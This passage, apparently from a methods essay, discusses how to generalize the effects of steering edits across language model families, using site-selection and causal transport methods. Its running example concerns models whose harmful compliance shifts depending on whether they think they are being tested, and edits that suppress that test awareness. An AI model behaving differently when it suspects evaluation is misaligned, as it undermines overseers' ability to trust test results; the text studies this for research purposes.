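The limit is tighter when the claim covers a fixed list of families. Suppose the list has 20 families and researchers draw ten at random. If all ten agree, the upper limit is three reversals among the 20, or 15 percent instead of 26, because if four families reversed, the chance of drawing none of them would be 4.3 percent.

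### Why available models are not a random sample

Researchers test models they can download and run on their hardware, and they favour ones used in other papers. Much of the evidence about edits therefore comes from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Trott points out that samples in cognitive science were similarly skewed, with English speakers from Western industrialized countries heavily overrepresented.

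An unrepresentative sample doesn't always bias the estimated average effect. According to *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022), a paper about trials in schools, it does if places where the programme works better are more likely to take part, or if the sample differs from the population in characteristics that change the effect.

The models used to test an edit are probably not a representative sample. Researchers often develop a method on a model where it works and then try it on similar models. They may also exclude models in which the direction fails, as Armstrong and colleagues did for good reasons. König and colleagues note that some developers test many variants privately and release the one with the best scores, so published models are already selected. Developers also often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check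 how the tested models differ from the rest.

More testing of the same kind doesn't fix this. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* examined 111 randomized trials of an energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites, based on detailed household data, substantially overstated the effect in the next 101. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities had also started with the households that used the most energy.

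As a simple example of the same bias, suppose an edit changes a behaviour by +6 points in half of all model families and by −4 in the other half, so the true average is +1. If researchers are four times as likely to test a family from the first half, their average will be about +4. Testing more families chosen in the same way would make this estimate more precise but no closer to +1.

### Choosing a few models on purpose

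If only five or six families can be tested, even a random sample proves little, so it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Economists have studied this problem in choosing sites for policy trials. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a researcher can put a limit on how much the effect could differ between any two sites. Its method picks the test sites that minimize the sum of the limits between each target site and its nearest tested site.

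Suppose six models have values of 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on some property, and an edit's effects on two models can differ more the further apart their values are. If we test the models at 1 and 9, the distances from each untested model to the nearest tested one add up to 4. If we test the models at 0 and 1, perhaps because they are the most popular, those distances add up to 25.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also show that if effects may vary a lot, the best prediction for an untested site uses only its nearest tested neighbour. Averaging over several sites reduces noise but includes evidence from some that may respond quite differently.

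The hard part for language models is measuring the distance between them. Da Silva and colleagues looked at several design choices and found none that predicted where steering fails. QwQ and Qwen3 are close in generation and developer, the obvious measures of distance, yet suppressing test awareness had opposite effects in them. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) proposes a Bayesian method for using earlier experimental results when choosing sites. Researchers testing a new edit could similarly use the effects of older edits in the same models to choose which models to test.

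Another strategy is to test models where the result seems most likely to fail. In *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), the researcher specifies a particular way the target population might differ before running the experiment, then selects sites that protect against the worst case of that shift. For an edit, this would mean including models with extreme values of a suspected moderator, such as the overlap between the edited direction and the outcome's direction. If the effect keeps the same sign in those models, that is more convincing than agreement among typical models.

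A reasonable set of 12 models might contain:

- one mid-sized chat model from each of six developers, none derived from or distilled from another
- two more sizes from one of those developers, trained separately and not cut down from a larger model
- two more post-training versions of one base model
- two models in which a suspected moderator predicts the opposite effect.

Only the first six models are suitable for counting agreement, and the bound applies strictly only if they were chosen at random. The other six help show what the effect depends on.

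### The transport formula

Researchers can sometimes correct a tested effect for a known difference between the source and the target. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a population where nobody has run one. They complain that researchers mostly list threats to generalization, rarely state the conditions that would justify it, and keep their own assumptions private.

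Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can take the effects by age from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages. For the average effect of an edit, the formula is

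τ\* = Σ τ(z) P\*(z)

where z is a group of cases, τ(z) is the effect within that group in the source, and P\*(z) is the group's share in the target.

Suppose, for simplicity, that on every request the unedited model thinks either that it is being tested, which makes it cautious, or that the scenario is unreal, which makes it comply. Suppose also that suppressing test awareness raises harmful compliance by 6 points on the first group of requests and lowers it by 4 points on the second.

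| Group of requests | Effect within the group | Share in source | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model thinks it is being tested | +6 | 80% | 20% |
| Model thinks the scenario is unreal | −4 | 20% | 80% |
| Average effect | | +4 | −2 |

The source average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = +4, and the target average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2. The sign reverses even though both models respond identically within each group. The average is positive whenever the first group makes up more than 40 percent of requests, so predicting the sign requires only knowing whether that share is above 40 percent.

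Nobody has to edit the target to use the formula. Counting the two kinds of thought in its ordinary written reasoning is enough.

### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on several assumptions.

- The effect within each group is the same in the source and the target.
- No unmeasured moderator differs between the models within a group. If one does, the first assumption will usually fail as well.
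- The edit has a comparable strength in both models, and the outcome has the same meaning.
- Every group in the target also occurs in the source, often enough to measure its effect.
- The groups are defined by what the model does before the edit.

If the edit changes which group a case falls into, the share of cases in each group must describe the target model after the edit. Bareinboim and Pearl show that observational data can sometimes supply these shares, because some people in the target city will have had the treatment anyway. This doesn't work for an unedited language model, because none of its cases have received the edit.

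They also warn that reweighting by a proxy can introduce errors. Suppose New York and Los Angeles have the same mix of ages but different reading skills, and researchers have recorded only reading skills. Age determines how people respond, so the average effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by reading skill would make the estimate wrong. The same could happen when written reasoning is used as a proxy for suspicion. If two models suspect tests equally often but one mentions it less, reweighting by mentions would adjust for a difference in suspicion that doesn't exist.

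Abdelnabi and Salem's data allow a rough check of the first two assumptions. Before the edit, the share of responses with thoughts of being tested differed by only about 5 points between QwQ and Qwen3, and the share with thoughts of an unreal scenario differed by about 1 point. If no response contained both kinds of thought, the two models had almost the same mix, and with shared effects the formula could produce a difference of at most about 10 points. The actual difference on the hypothetical tasks was 47 points.

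The two sets of figures come from different requests, but that difference probably doesn't explain that reversal. The first assumption more likely failed, since the edit may not have changed the same thoughts in both models.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the source experiment in the example used 500 requests, 400 in the first group and 100 in the second, and the results were equally noisy in both. The target estimate gives 80 percent of the weight to the group with 100 requests, so its standard error is 1.8 times that of the source average.

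### Intervals instead of a single number

The classical theory gives a formula only when its assumptions allow one. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) tries to draw useful conclusions in two situations where the classical theory gives no answer. In the first, the target effect can't be computed even with data from the target, for example because an unmeasured factor influences both who gets a treatment and how well they recover. In the second, there are no data from the target.

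A causal abstraction is a mapping between two causal models that preserves the effects of interventions. Felekis and colleagues look for a single mapping that carries every effect from the source to the target. If an exact mapping exists, all the effects transfer together. But several effects can each be transportable by their own formulas even when no single mapping fits them all. Felekis and colleagues call this the compatibility gap.

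When no exact mapping exists, the method uses the best approximate one and converts its remaining error into an interval. The interval is guaranteed to contain the target effect if the target differs from the source by no more than a preset limit. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when that limit was large enough to cover the actual difference. Stating the direction of the expected difference in advance made the intervals several times narrower when the intervals with and without a stated direction were both informative.

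The idea also applies to the example above. If the effects within groups might differ between the models by up to 1.5 points, the target effect is between −3.5 and −0.5, so it is still negative. If they might differ by up to 3 points, the range is −5 to +1, and the sign is unknown. Researchers could base the limit on this difference on how much the effects within groups varied among the families they tested.

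The full method is far from ready for language models. It requires a causal diagram that the source and target share, which nobody has for two transformers, and a list of the places where they may differ. The practical algorithm also covers only linear relationships with added noise. For now, the method is useful here mainly as a reason to report a range and the assumption behind it.

### Testing a forecast

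A moderator that explains past results may only fit their noise, so it should be tested on new ones. One of the better candidates, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), uses the logit lens to score how often the right answer is already the model's top prediction at an intermediate layer. Across 24 concepts in five models, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how strongly steering worked. Scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted the effects in Llama-8B almost as well, with a correlation of 0.88.

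This correlation is impressive, but it gives little information about how models differ. It shows that concepts that are easy to steer in one model are also easy to steer in another. A measure could rank the concepts perfectly in every model and still never predict that two models will respond differently. The 24 concepts also had matching prompt formats and two possible answers each. With five more varied sets of tasks, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18, which was not significant.

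*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict side effects from measurements taken before steering, and reports scores separately for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Good scores in each model wouldn't show that a rule learned from two of them works in the third. The direction of a side effect is also harder to predict than its size. Ong and colleagues found that the size depends largely on the affected behaviour, while the direction depends on the combination of the affected behaviour and the steered one.

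A good test of a moderator starts with written predictions. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* is a useful example. Before computing any result on the held-out data, the researchers locked a short document for each model. It fixed the data split, the layers, the method for constructing the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical threshold for passing. They then reported every outcome, including the failures. For a claim about the sign of an edit's effect, the document should also state how to compute the moderator, which of its values predict an increase, and the smallest effect that matters.

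The next step is to leave out one family at a time, fit the rule on the others, and forecast the sign of the edit's effect in the family left out, which gives one forecast per family. Each family has to include all its fine-tuned, merged, pruned and distilled relatives. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* divides its 143 Qwen2.5-7B relatives into 105 for training, 20 for development and 18 for testing. This fairly tests predictions for another relative of Qwen2.5-7B, but it wouldn't show whether they work for Gemma.

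The forecasts should be compared with always predicting the most common direction. If an edit raises a behaviour in eight of ten families, that strategy is right 80 percent of the time, so a useful moderator has to identify the other two. A random pick of two families would get both right one time in 45, so identifying both would be fairly strong evidence for the moderator. With only one reversal among the ten, a random pick would find it one time in ten, so a correct forecast wouldn't be convincing. Clear reversals are so rare that researchers will probably have to seek out families where the moderator predicts one.

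Forecasts can also be probabilities, scored with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an increase and the outcome, which is 1 for an increase and 0 for a decrease. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the result is an increase and 0.81 if it is a decrease. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores worse than an uncertain one.

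Some results should be reported as inconclusive. Sadeghi and Becker set criteria in advance for strong and weak transfer between models. In 11 of 12 model pairs, steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect after transfer than detection directions kept of their accuracy. But only three pairs met the criteria for a clear classification, so Sadeghi and Becker report a consistent tendency and list the other nine pairs as inconclusive.

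Researchers could forecast the confidence reversal by applying the overlap formula to each model before abliteration. They could test in the same way whether Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score predicts which transferred directions fail.

### When to test the target instead

If the target model's weights are available, measuring the edit's effect directly is better than any forecast from other families. Forecasting with a moderator that requires the target's activations saves little work, because anyone who can read the activations can usually change them too. Such a forecast is mainly useful for testing the moderator or for screening hundreds of models before choosing which to edit.

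Outsiders can't edit a closed model or compute a moderator from its activations, so they can predict an edit's effect only from properties that show in the output, such as the kinds of thoughts in visible reasoning. The developer can test the edit directly, and asking for that test is better than relying on a long chain of assumptions.

For a model that doesn't exist yet, even the mix of groups is a guess. König and colleagues point out that if smaller models are tested instead, only checks on larger models can establish whether the results hold at a larger scale. Some edits can't be tested in small models, as Aamir and Bin Adil found for capitulation. The best option is probably to publish a forecast before the model's release and score it afterwards, since every new family is a new test.

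*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes a table of the evidence needed for increasingly strong interpretations of an edit. The table below does the same for increasingly broad claims about where an edit works.

| Claim about the edit's sign | Evidence it needs | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It holds in this model | Several refits of the edit, measured in this model on the kind of prompts it will meet | One fitted edit, or a result from a related model |
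| It holds throughout this family | A test of every model on a stated list, including all sizes and post-training versions | Several random seeds, or copies cut down from one model |
| It holds in most families | At least five independent families, drawn at random, that all agree | Many models from two or three families |
| It holds in at least 90% of families | About 30 such families that all agree, or fewer from a short fixed list | A positive average effect |
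| A moderator determines it | Forecasts fixed in advance for whole families left out, including several correctly predicted reversals | A good fit to families already tested |
| It holds in a closed or future model | Effects within groups that stay similar across tested families, a measured or bounded mix of groups in the target, and an interval that excludes zero | The average over tested models |
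| It holds in any transformer that meets stated conditions | An argument that the conditions guarantee the sign, and no exception among models that meet them | Any number of agreeing models without such an argument |
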